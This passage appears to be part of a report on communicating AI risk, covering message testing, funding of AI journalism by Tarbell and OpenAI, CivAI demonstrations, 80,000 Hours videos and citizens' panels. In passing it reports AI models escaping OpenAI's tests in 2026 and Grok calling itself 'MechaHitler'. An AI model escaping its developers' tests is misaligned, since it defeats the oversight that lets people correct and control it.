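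An earlier test of stories about AI points the same way. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that the most compelling story had an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI. All the other stories came from news reports, but this one was invented, so people can picture a danger that is not yet real. The essay contrasts it with a thought experiment in which somebody asks an AI for an exact copy of a strawberry, down to its cells. Specialists may see why that request could be dangerous, but most readers will not.

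Journalists explained the reaction to Coxon's resignation in a similar way. Fortune (2026) suggested that the warning spread further than earlier ones because the Hugging Face incident gave people a concrete example and many were already worried about jobs and data centres. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared the warning to being told just before take-off by Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Both explanations are plausible, but neither outlet tested them. They would also explain why Trippenbach and colleagues found so little interest in extinction in 2025, before the incident.

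### Whether one law leads to another

The choice of message matters less if a law against one danger also reduces the other, as Trippenbach and colleagues think it could. Public anger about chatbots and suicide might lead legislators to require independent audits and safety testing before release, establish legal liability and protect whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same rules and staff to deal with catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting political cause.

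The entrepreneur's essay gives a British example. After the schoolgirl Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. Coverage dealt first with what children saw online and later with how companies designed their platforms. The Online Safety Act that followed went well beyond the original case, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. In a single session in 2025, California legislators passed one law on companion chatbots and another on the most powerful AI models. This shows only that the two can pass together. The essay calls the step from narrow laws to broad ones "unproven".

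Trippenbach and colleagues also admit that legislators might stop at shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. American laws on companion chatbots so far partly support that fear, since requiring chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine does nothing to prevent a model from escaping. To prevent this, campaigners would have to connect each harm to the wider rules they want, which would eventually mean mentioning the larger danger.

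How soon they need to do so depends on what they are asking for. Engagious found that participants supported all six policies in its script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing, a duty to report incidents, an off switch and stronger controls on exports of AI chips. A campaigner who wants those measures may not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause extinction. But none of the six would halt the development of superintelligence, which MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI want to do.

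Some people who worry about AI safety would rather not build a popular movement at all. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht warns that advocates who try to organise public concern are "summoning spirits" they cannot control. Trippenbach and colleagues cite Leicht approvingly, because they too oppose a movement narrowly about AI safety. But the warning also applies to their own plan, because people who join out of fear for their jobs may demand a ban on automation or settle for compensation, and neither would make a dangerous model safer.

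## How organisations try to improve reporting

Most people hear about AI from reporters who have little time and often little training in the subject. Several non-profit organisations try to help by paying for reporters' time, finding them experts, keeping records of past AI failures, and supplying better pictures and reference works. Some of the money comes from donors who regard AI as very dangerous, and critics ask whether it biases the coverage.

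### A press release and an afternoon

Suppose a council buys an AI system that picks out housing benefit claims for fraud investigators to check. In a press release, the council announces that the system is 92% accurate and will save £2 million a year. A local newspaper reporter has one afternoon to cover it. She prints both figures and quotes one councillor who is delighted and another who has "concerns about AI". Her editor illustrates the story with a picture of a white robot at a keyboard.

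An article can be accurate without telling readers what might go wrong or who would suffer. AIhub's *AI UK* (2023) describes a conference panel whose speakers complained that many articles take companies' press releases at face value and focus on what a system can do rather than on the people who chose it. They wanted reporters to ask who decided an algorithm was acceptable for a particular task, why, and where it would be used. Reporters can do this only if they think of such questions and have time to pursue the answers.

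### Paying for time and training

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, an American non-profit founded in 2022, pays for journalists' training and their time in newsrooms. Its *Fellowship* describes a one-year programme in which fellows study AI and journalism full-time for three months, then work as reporters in a newsroom for nine. Salaries range from $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows with at least seven years' experience. Past hosts include CBS News, Time and MIT Technology Review. Tarbell took on seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, an article critical of the programme.

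A fellowship gives journalists time at work to learn about AI, which the German and New Zealand journalists complained they had to do in their spare time or not at all. But Tarbell's partner newsrooms are in seven large cities, including Hong Kong and Washington, so the council reporter's newspaper is unlikely to host a fellow.

A grant would suit her better. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications*, describes grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for experienced journalists anywhere in the world, freelance or on a newspaper's staff. The money can pay for a reporter's time, and government use of AI is one of the topics Tarbell wants covered. With a few weeks paid for, she could request the contract and test results under freedom of information law, then look for claimants the system had wrongly flagged.

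The Pulitzer Center, which surveyed journalists about the obstacles to reporting on AI, also funds investigations of this kind and trains reporters and editors. Training editors may matter as much as training reporters, since the research on stem-cell coverage suggested that explanations appear in publications that want them.

In October 2026 Tarbell moved from helping individuals to funding newsrooms. It plans to give newsrooms and other media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026). The first grants were $250,000 to a politics and money team at NPR, the American public broadcaster, and $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly show that technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose make with NPR.

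Most of the new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) puts Tarbell's earlier giving at about $400,000 over four years. That sum must exclude fellows' salaries, because paying 16 fellows even the lowest current salary would cost $1.2 million a year.

Tarbell's priorities for the fund include scrutiny of leading AI companies, lobbying, incidents, jobs, and "foundational explainers". The explainers come closest to addressing the problem of unexplained risks. Newsrooms can apply until 11 December 2026, so the fund has had little chance to affect coverage yet.

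### Experts, past cases and pictures

The council reporter could find out what 92% means within the hour if she reached the right statistician. The Science Media Centre, a London charity founded in 2002, puts reporters in touch with such experts. Its staff collect researchers' comments on science in the news, send them to reporters, hold press briefings and help reporters find people to interview. Universities, research funders and companies help fund the centre, which caps most donations so that it does not depend on any one donor.

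A statistician would ask how many claims are fraudulent in the first place. Suppose the council handles 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and the system judges 92% of the fraudulent claims and 92% of the honest ones correctly:

| Claims | Picked out | Not picked out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 184 | 16 | 200 |
| Honest | 784 | 9,016 | 9,800 |
| Total | 968 | 9,032 | 10,000 |

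The system finds nearly all the frauds, but about four in five of the people it sends to investigators have done nothing wrong. How much that matters depends on what the council does next. An official might just reread the file, or might stop someone's rent money during the investigation. The reporter can now ask the council which it does, a question she would not have thought of before.

Services that put journalists in touch with experts work less well when experts disagree. A journalist who asks about the chance of human extinction will get an estimate that depends on which expert the staff suggest, whereas any competent statistician would produce much the same table. A list of names would not have helped one Chinese journalist, who could not tell which experts at a forum were right.

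Reporters can find past cases in incident databases. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, is a public collection of events in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that gathers news reports automatically. If the reporter searched for benefit fraud, she would find the case in the Netherlands, where tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits, partly because of a program that scored claims for risk. The Dutch government resigned over this in 2021. She could then ask the council which safeguards it has that the Dutch lacked.

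These databases consist largely of news reports, so they contain only what somebody noticed and published. They will not include a person who was refused a loan because of a faulty program and never learned why. A rise in recorded incidents may also mean that more journalists are covering AI. Reporters can safely use the databases to find examples, but not to estimate how often AI fails.

Better Images of AI, a non-profit project, offers free pictures by artists who show the people, data and equipment involved in AI, so that editors don't have to use white robots and glowing brains. If a story is about a council program that scores forms, for example, a picture of a robot at a keyboard suggests a machine with intentions, which is the wrong thing to worry about in that case. An editor can change the picture in a minute, but a better picture won't make up for an explanation missing from the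 article.

### A reference work for reporters

Reporters who cover climate change can turn to the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Betts argues that AI reporters have no equivalent, so gaps in their knowledge carry over into public debate. The best candidate for that role is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that handle many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT. It reviews what these models can do, which risks they pose and how developers and governments might manage those risks.

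None of Betts's eight interviewees mentioned the report. She does not give their reasons, but she points out that it covers only general-purpose AI, while many of the high-risk systems they wrote about do a single job. The report probably wouldn't cover the council's fraud program either, or any standard for judging its accuracy. It was also new, since its first full edition appeared in January 2025, the year of the articles Betts studied. It was meant for policymakers rather than reporters with little time.

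The report would be more useful for a story about loss of control, because a reporter could learn from it what researchers have observed in tests, what they only infer, and where they disagree. But the 2026 edition came out in February, so it could not cover the models that escaped from OpenAI's tests that summer. An IPCC assessment can stay useful for years because climate science changes more slowly than AI does.

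The two reports also carry different political weight. Governments approve the summary of each major IPCC report line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dismiss the findings later. The experts who write the AI report have the final say over its contents, so they can publish faster and don't have to soften their conclusions to satisfy governments, but no government has approved the text line by line.

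Even an authoritative reference work may do little to help news articles explain a subject in more depth. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, yet basic climate facts remained rare in the New York Times for decades afterwards. Reporters could look the facts up, but they evidently did not think their articles needed them.

With the other kinds of help, the council story might change like this:

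| Part of the story | Written in an afternoon | Written with help | Source of the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | "92% accurate" | Most people picked out may be honest | Statistician found through a contact service |
| Precedent | None | The Dutch affair, and what the council does differently | Incident database |
| Responsibility | "The council has bought a system" | Who chose it, what else they considered, what happens to people it picks out | Weeks of work paid for by a grant |
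| Danger | "Concerns about AI" | Honest tenants may lose rent money during an investigation | Interviews with claimants, also paid for by the grant |
| Picture | White robot | Staff and paperwork in a benefits office | Image library |

None of this forces the council or its supplier to answer. The supplier might call its test results a trade secret, and the reporter would then know what was missing but be unable to print it. Betts therefore wants a legal duty of transparency as well, and cites the European Union's Digital Services Act as a workable model. That law requires the largest online platforms to assess their risks and open some data to researchers. A similar duty for companies that sell AI to public bodies might help the council reporter more than a fellowship would.

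### Reporters paid by people who fear AI

Fellowships and grants mean that somebody outside the newsroom pays for the journalism, a difficulty that pictures and databases mostly avoid. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million in gifts to Tarbell since 2022. Coefficient Giving, a foundation set up to manage the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave 89% of it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, gave 8%, and the institute gave $150,000 (under 1%). Moskovitz signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and the institute organised the pause letter.

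The dispute over this money became public after NBC News published *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* in October 2025. The article reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits critical of it, and that they regarded the subpoenas as intimidation. Tani (2025) revealed in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC. OpenAI objected that Tarbell had paid the reporter and that one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, was among the groups in the story. It did not object to the reporting itself. NBC then added a disclosure to the article.

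OpenAI's complaint about disclosure was fair. Readers should have been told from the start that the institute was a party to the dispute and had helped to fund the organisation that paid the journalist. But the complaint gives no reason to doubt that the subpoenas existed or that the non-profits felt threatened. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings.

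The Washington Examiner reviewed what the 2025 fellows had published and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics, and that many of their angles were popular with effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its followers think AI could destroy humanity. Yet the review's examples are mostly present harms, such as deepfakes, cheating, biased models and chatbots that might encourage self-harm, which many reporters without a fellowship also cover. The Examiner did not compare the fellows with unfunded reporters on the same subject, so the review could not show whether the funding had changed their coverage.

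Tarbell points to several safeguards in reply. Crosson describes one firewall between donors and Tarbell's work, and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms it supports. Editors at the host newsroom assign and edit the fellows' work. Tarbell names every donor who gives more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and the publisher of The Verge told Tani that the fellows answered to editors there, not to Tarbell.

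These rules protect individual articles fairly well but do less about earlier decisions, such as who gets a fellowship and which subjects get money. Tarbell says it judges applicants on journalism and knowledge of AI, not ideology. But it also advertises on a forum for effective altruists. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a post there, described the ideal applicant as someone "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence" and said journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". An advertisement that promises influence over policy will attract some people who want it, though they might still report fairly.

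A funder can also tilt coverage by choosing which subjects to pay for, without pressuring any reporter. In October 2025 NBC announced large layoffs, a month after it took on a fellow whose salary Tarbell paid. If outside money keeps AI reporters employed while other reporting jobs disappear, the funder affects which issues the public hears about, even if every story is sound. McCombs and Shaw looked for this agenda-setting effect in 1968, in coverage where editors rather than a foundation chose the subjects.

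The field is also small, and the same people keep appearing. Creative Writing News lists Newton among the outside journalists who judge Tarbell's smaller reporting grants, and his new show later received the first grant from the larger fund. There is no sign that the judges influenced that award. Roose told the news site Semafor that Tarbell had not interfered when Newton previously worked with it at the newsletter Platformer. Tarbell would still be easier to defend if it barred its grant judges from receiving grants.

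Tani thought that fellows had produced real scoops, including some that were positive about AI and some that criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But he advised editors to be cautious about accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view, because trust in the media was already low. His employer, Semafor, had briefly taken a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

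### The industry pays too

AI companies also give money to newsrooms. *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. By Tofel's count, OpenAI has given newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google, while Anthropic has yet to start. Tofel used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, and some of OpenAI's money went through two organisations that occasionally employ him as a consultant.

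Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, reports that OpenAI is paying for the entire next round of AI fellowships at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news. Half of the funding is cash and half is credits for OpenAI's own products. Such funding mostly helps newsrooms use AI, whereas Tarbell's pays them to report on it. The money could still influence reporting, since a newspaper that has built its tools on OpenAI's models has a reason to avoid annoying the company.

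Tofel does not want newsrooms to refuse the money. He trusts editors to resist pressure, but thinks a bigger gift makes it more tempting not to criticise the giver. He advises newsrooms to name the AI company even when the money came through an intermediary, to expect the funding to end, and to put a matching effort into holding the industry to account. He worries less about rich individuals, because he expects there to be many of them with different motives. This offers little reassurance about Tarbell, which has received almost nine-tenths of its money from a single foundation.

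Technology companies and investors can also bypass newsrooms. In 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, reportedly for low hundreds of millions of dollars (Semafor, *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem*, 2026). That is at least ten times the size of Tarbell's new fund. The Nation (2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm whose co-founder Marc Andreessen is a leading accelerationist, hired journalists to run its own media operation after reporters began asking critical questions about the firm.

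The cheapest way for companies to influence the news is to be its source. The Reuters Institute's 2018 study found that more of the sources in British AI coverage came from industry than from any other group, and the council's 92% figure reached the newspaper at no cost to the supplier. Reporters regard this kind of help as ordinary news gathering, so nobody discloses it at the end of an article.

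### Counting stories

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether any of these methods changes what newspapers print. The organisations that run them mostly count what they have produced or funded. Tarbell's appeal to donors, *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, set a target of supporting 1,000 high-quality stories at major outlets by 2029. Meeting that target would show how many stories Tarbell had supported, but some of them might have appeared anyway, and a high-quality story can still leave a risk unexplained.

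The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz raised the same doubt in a 2025 review that Manifund reproduces. He thought AI journalism needed to improve and would have been happy for Tarbell to have more money, but he was not sure that people who want to do this work need fellowships. He also had no trouble finding technology reporting to read.

Tarbell could test whether its fellowships improve reporting, because it already sets applicants a work test and interviews them. Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won a fellowship with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be about equally able. They could collect everything both groups published about AI over the next two years. Coders who did not know which articles came from fellows could then grade how fully each article explained the risks it raised, as Betts did in New Zealand. The coders could also record which risks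 each reporter covered, to test the Washington Examiner's charge that Tarbell's funding steers coverage towards its donors' concerns.

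## How organisations reach the public without the press

Some organisations address the public directly. They use demonstrations, videos and courses to inform people about AI, and citizens' panels to gather their views as well. In a citizens' panel, a group of ordinary people, chosen to reflect the population, hears evidence, questions experts and then tells decision-makers what it wants.

### A forgery of your own face

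CivAI, an American non-profit, gives people live demonstrations of what AI can do. One reporter agreed to be the target of a demonstration and described it in the Hermiston Herald's *Cybersecurity group put me through shocking cyberattack demo*. It consisted of a personalised phishing email, fake images, a cloned voice and a fake news story. Lucas Hansen, one of CivAI's two founders, said policymakers had already heard about AI-assisted fraud "a bajillion times", so he wanted to "show not tell".

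Anyone can try a simpler version on Stay Safe Online, a cybersecurity charity's website. Visitors choose a famous person as the sender, see how AI analyses a target's weak points, and get a phishing email that uses them. They can reply to it or click the link to find out where it leads. Another public tool lets people make a deepfake of themselves in a few seconds. *Demos of AI-Powered Cybersecurity Threats* explains that CivAI keeps its more detailed cybercrime demonstrations for organisations it has approved, because criminals might misuse them.

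CivAI has given more than 100 briefings to civil society organisations, according to its *Contact Us* page. It also shows its work to state lawmakers. The founders, both software engineers, told Pluribus News that they do not recommend particular laws and only want to provide a "foundational education". That probably helps them get meetings with politicians of both parties.

CivAI calls its demonstrations "simple, intuitive, and incontrovertible" evidence. A convincing fake proves that software can make one, but it doesn't show how often criminals use such software or how many people they fool. A legislator who sees a demonstration could overestimate both. The founders, like reporters, can show fraud more easily than a loss of control over AI, which they could demonstrate only with a simulation or a replay of a laboratory test.

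CivAI counts its briefings, but that does not measure what audiences learned. In two large randomised experiments on political video, people were more likely to believe an event had happened if they saw it on video than if they read about it, but video had much less of an advantage in changing their attitudes or behaviour. A senator may similarly leave a briefing convinced that voice cloning works and still see no need for a new law.

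### Ten million views

80,000 Hours, a non-profit best known for career advice, started making long videos about AI risk in 2025. It hoped its first would get 15,000 to 50,000 views. The video had 8.9 million by December and has since passed 10 million, according to a later post by 80,000 Hours.

That video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, dramatises AI 2027, a scenario in which companies race to build AI that improves itself. The presenter, Aric Floyd, is a former actor, and the crew used cinema cameras, props and studio lighting. The second video is about the day in 2025 when the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler".

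| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched, by 80,000 Hours' estimate | $0.11 | $0.39 |

Total hours watched divided by views comes to a little over nine minutes per view for each video. That is far longer than most people spend on a news article, but the average viewer still missed about two-thirds of the video. When a scenario is told in order, the missed part probably includes the later steps, which are the hardest to believe and most need explaining.

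Some commenters called the first video speculative or alarmist, and one critic complained that it told a story without making an argument. 80,000 Hours seems to have partly agreed. When introducing a later video, it said that the first two had addressed its central message only indirectly, and that it wanted to go through the whole argument at least once.

The organisation admits that it has no good data on who watches the videos or whether they change anyone's behaviour. It guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour reading its website, a range so wide that it effectively doesn't know. It could find out for less than the videos cost to make. It could pay a random half of a group to watch one of them and the other half to watch something unrelated, then ask everyone a month later how the scenario is supposed to unfold and what evidence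 there is for each step.

### Courses, and what people learn

A course takes more commitment than a video. The best-known public course is probably Elements of AI, which the University of Helsinki and a Finnish technology company launched in 2018. It is free, requires no programming, and has had more than a million sign-ups worldwide. That total includes people who gave up after the first lesson, so it is a better measure of demand for such courses than of their effect.

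Who teaches a course on AI may matter as much as how many people take it. In an essay that Ibison discusses, Tania Duarte and Ismael Kherroubi Garcia argue that if governments and charities don't teach people about AI, technology companies will, and will present it as unambiguously positive. They want courses to cover AI's social effects as well as the technology. A scheme in Manchester covered both. Over two free days, volunteers learned how a model finds patterns in data, how bias arises and what the law requires, and practised predicting the harm a product might do. They could then join a panel to question developers about their plans.

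Researchers have rarely measured whether any of this improves understanding. The studies by Wilson and by Kestin and Soares tracked how opinions changed but did not test what people had learned. At the Harvard talk, newcomers' confidence in their own estimates of the risk rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than anyone else's. They may have understood the subject better, or a good speaker may only have made them feel that they did.

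In *Atlas of AI Risks*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2025) report a randomised test of an interactive map on 140 American adults. Each dot on the map represents one use of facial recognition, such as unlocking a phone or tracking people in public spaces. Selecting a dot shows the risks and benefits of that use, and what could reduce the risks. Of those who used the map, 53% thought it gave a balanced view, compared with 32% of those who used a display from the AI Incident Database. The researchers, who worked for the technology company Nokia, did not test what people remembered. A display can also seem balanced to readers who don't know what it leaves out.

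### How a citizens' panel works

In autumn 2023, the British non-profit Connected by Data organised the People's Panel on AI. Its 11 members of the public spent several days in London at the AI Fringe, a series of talks held alongside the summit of ministers and executives at Bletchley Park. In *Let's give people power over AI*, Connected by Data's directors, Tennison and Davies, argue that decisions about AI at work and in communities should include everyone and not only "the privileged few".

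Larger panels follow much the same steps, which *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes for citizens' assemblies and similar bodies:

1. Organisers invite a random sample of the population. Those who accept enter a lottery, which organisers arrange so that the members match the population in characteristics such as age and sex.
2. Members study the subject, usually from briefing papers that present several sides. The People's Panel attended talks at the Fringe and tried out AI tools.
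3. Members question experts, preferably ones who disagree with each other.
4. They discuss what they have heard in small groups, with a moderator who stops anyone from dominating.
5. They agree on recommendations.
6. They or the organisers deliver the recommendations to people who can act on them. The People's Panel addressed government, industry, academics and civil society.

One of the panel's recommendations was training to help people move safely into work that involves AI. Many people fear for their jobs, but ministers cannot do much about that fear without a specific proposal. A government can fund training, and the public can later check whether it did.

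A full citizens' assembly has about 100 members, who meet for around 20 days. A deliberative poll is quicker. The political scientist James Fishkin, who now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, devised the method in the 1980s. Participants hear evidence, discuss it and question experts, as assembly members do, but instead of agreeing on recommendations they fill in a questionnaire at the start and again at the end. The change between the two shows how people's views might shift if they had time to consider the subject.

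| Exercise | Date | Participants | Subject | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI | 2023 | 11 in Britain | AI in general | Connected by Data |
| Meta Community Forum | 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Chatbots | Stanford, with Meta |
| National Deliberation on AI Policies | October 2025 | 202 across the United States and 52 in Colorado | Rules for programs that make decisions about people | Stanford |
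| Industry-Wide Forum | November 2025 | 503 in the United States and India | AI agents | Stanford, with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash |

### How a worry becomes a demand

The Industry-Wide Forum discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, such as booking and paying for a flight. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants liked the idea of agents doing low-risk chores but were wary of letting them handle medical or financial matters. During discussion they became more open to this if there were safeguards, such as requiring an agent to get the user's approval before completing an action.

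Suppose a woman in one of the groups says that she doesn't trust AI with her money. A man asks what she thinks would go wrong, and she describes an agent buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day. Someone else says he would happily let an agent compare prices. The group realises that they all object to the same step, when the money leaves the account. They have turned a general distrust of AI into a Specific requirement that the agent ask before it pays, which an engineer can build and a regulator can test.

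But people can reach the same demand without a panel. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that helped with the forum, also runs Global Dialogues, a series of international consultations. In *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, the project reports that people preferred agents that ask before acting, even if that made them slower. Among those who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when the AI made a mistake. Discussion in the Stanford forum seems to have added the condition under which cautious people would change their minds.

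Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants also wanted agents to respect local customs, and to do so by asking the user rather than guessing from location or language. A developer might not have thought of that distinction, since guessing is less trouble when the guess is right.

### Opinion before and after

People often change their minds in deliberative polls and usually know more by the end, according to research by Fishkin and others summarised in *DeliberationBench* (2026). The research also found that opponents can move closer together on complicated policy questions, though not on symbolic ones tied to people's identities.

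The 2023 forum on chatbots followed this pattern. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes how samples in four countries gave their views before and after questioning panels of competing experts. At the start, people who had never used a chatbot were much less willing than users to let one be offensive. Such gaps generally narrowed as both groups changed their views, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024). *Science and Technology*, from CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab, reports that participants also became more positive about AI, especially those who had known little about it. This lends some support to the deficit view of public worry, but an AI company helped set up the event where participants got their information.

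At a December 2024 workshop on AI regulation in Taiwan, discussion changed participants' views more on some questions than on others. vTaiwan, a project that brings the public into policymaking, asked participants to vote on the same statements before and after it. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that the average vote on one statement rose from −0.17 (slight disagreement) to 0.69 (clear agreement). But only 30% changed their vote on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. People seem to have had firmer views on that question beforehand.

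To know whether the discussion caused a change, organisers need a control group that answers both questionnaires but does not take part. Suppose that during a month of alarming news, support for a law rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 48% in the control group. The discussion then accounts for about seven of the 15 points, and the news or something else accounts for the rest. In the National Deliberation, the lab compared participants with control groups of 273 people across the country and 67 in Colorado, according to its page *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three of the lab's online events, could not isolate the effect of discussion in one of them because that event had no control group.

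### Who sets the question

Organisers choose the briefing papers and the experts, so they could steer a panel without telling anyone what to think. People who run discussions about AI have noticed that the advance reading influences the conversation. Stanford's main safeguard is outside review. Academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials from its forum on agents for balance and accuracy. Some of the reviewers then served as experts, which kept industry from being the only source of information but also meant that a small group shaped both the reading and the answers.

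Reviewing the papers does not help if the problem is the question participants are asked. Meta lists the forum's guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see most value in them. Both are based on the assumption that companies will build agents. A participant who thought companies should stop could say so in a small group, but the forum was not set up to measure support for that view. The National Deliberation, by contrast, covered a Colorado law on programs that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care, and participants were asked about the legal duties of the companies behind those programs.

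Big technology companies commission deliberative projects often enough that Malkin and Alnemr have written a paper about them, described on The Living Library, a website on innovation in government. Companies have good reason to take part because they can change their products faster than a parliament can pass a law. But they also gain a reputation for listening, whatever they do afterwards. Cohere's chief AI officer said the forum underscored "the importance of our key focus areas". Meta's representative praised the collaboration, but neither named a product that their company would change.

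### Eleven people and a whole country

A panel of eleven people cannot represent Britain as a poll does, because each person makes up 9% of it. The National Deliberation was larger, but its results still have a margin of error of about seven percentage points for the 202 participants across the country and almost 14 for the 52 in Colorado. People who agree to give up several days may also be more interested in AI than those who decline, and a lottery that balances age and sex will not correct for that.

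Defenders of panels reply that polls already count opinions, and that a panel shows which reasons people find convincing once they have heard the other side. That is a fair answer as long as nobody presents the panel's conclusions as what the country wants. The public has not read the briefing papers, and a politician who adopts a panel's recommendation still has to persuade everyone who wasn't on it.

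Changes of opinion may also wear off. There is little evidence on this for panels about AI. In a related study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers contacted people again months after a single persuasive conversation. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and only about 14% of the AI persuaders' effect remained. A panel's effects might last longer, because a panel runs for longer than one conversation and nobody is supposed to be promoting a conclusion. Fading also matters less for a panel than for a video, because a panel's written recommendations remain even if its members return to their old views, while a video's effect depends on viewers remembering it.

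### Whether anybody listens

Governments can ignore a citizens' panel's recommendations. Ireland is the usual example of a country that acted on them. Its citizens' bodies recommended legalising same-sex marriage and abortion, the government called referendums, and voters approved both. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without filter", but the government then weakened or dropped many of them. Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have since made such panels a permanent part of city government, which makes them harder to ignore than a one-off event.

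The early signs from public consultation on AI are poor. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examines how Australia, Colombia and the United States asked the public to comment on AI risks and policy. None of the three made a particular effort to hear from a varied group, and policymakers largely failed to respond to the comments. Because these were open calls for written comments, respondents were self-selected and a minister could dismiss them as unrepresentative. A panel chosen by lottery would be harder to dismiss on those grounds, but the People's Panel had a different weakness, since it met alongside the summit rather than as part of it and no government had promised to respond.

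### What experts learn from the public

Most of these exercises aim to change what the public knows. Deliberative polls measure participants' opinions twice but do not track whether the experts' opinions change, so the evidence that experts learn anything comes mainly from the experts themselves.

A researcher who presented a review of evidence on public attitudes to AI in Parliament wrote that the review had "benefited enormously" from the People's Panel. The researcher also wrote, in the University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions*, that the review's wording should reflect what people had said about their lives. So the panel was still influencing experts after the summit, even if its effect on ministers is hard to see.

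Bogucka and colleagues knew more than the public about what goes wrong with facial recognition, but they learned from the public how to present it in their map. Before designing the map, they asked 40 Americans to write emails to regulators, calling for particular uses to be banned or expanded. Most of the risks people raised were to society as a whole. They barely mentioned technical faults or misuse, which cause most recorded incidents, and together they thought of only 22 uses. The researchers therefore used a language model to produce a fuller list of 138. They based the design on what people asked for: concrete examples, different levels of detail, and risks to the individual shown separately from risks to society.

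### A Climate Outreach for AI

A communications specialist who has worked on climate change for more than ten years has proposed a permanent body to do this kind of work for AI. It would be modelled on Climate Outreach, a British charity that studies how to talk to the public about climate change. The charity's project Britain Talks Climate began with a survey of more than 10,000 people. It sorted the population into seven groups by their values, found out what mattered to each group and whom it trusted, and published the results as a free toolkit. The charity also trains doctors, religious leaders and other people who are not climate experts to discuss the subject with people who trust them.

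The AI version would save money by asking those seven groups about AI, and would build on a British survey of 3,513 people that already covers attitudes to particular uses of AI. Several organisations test messages about AI, as did the campaigners who compared messages about jobs with messages about extinction, and others run courses. The proposal's author found no organisation that did all of this work and shared the results freely, and thought the largest gap was in training trusted messengers to reach sceptical adults who don't look for information.

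Readers of the proposal raised two main doubts. The first was whether low public engagement is what holds back AI policy, since helping officials or professional bodies might be more useful. Researchers disagree about how much public opinion influences American policy, and the author expected only modest shifts in opinion even if the project went well. The second was that AI needs a different kind of organisation from climate change, because the audience is different and it is harder to appear neutral.

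The second doubt is more serious. Climate Outreach can be neutral between political parties because it starts from a scientific consensus that people are warming the planet. An organisation advising on how to talk about AI risk would first have to decide which risks to talk about, and specialists disagree about that. Gebru and her colleagues would object if it led with extinction, and Soares would object if it left extinction out. Its funding would raise the same questions that Tarbell's does in journalism. The wide use of Climate Outreach's materials is also evidence that communicators like them, but not that the materials have changed what the public thinks.

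A citizens' panel could help the new body choose which risks to explain. A representative group would hear from people on every side and list what it most wanted explained, and the body could start from that list rather than from its donors' priorities. The body would still have to find experts whom all sides accept, and someone would have to pay for the panel.
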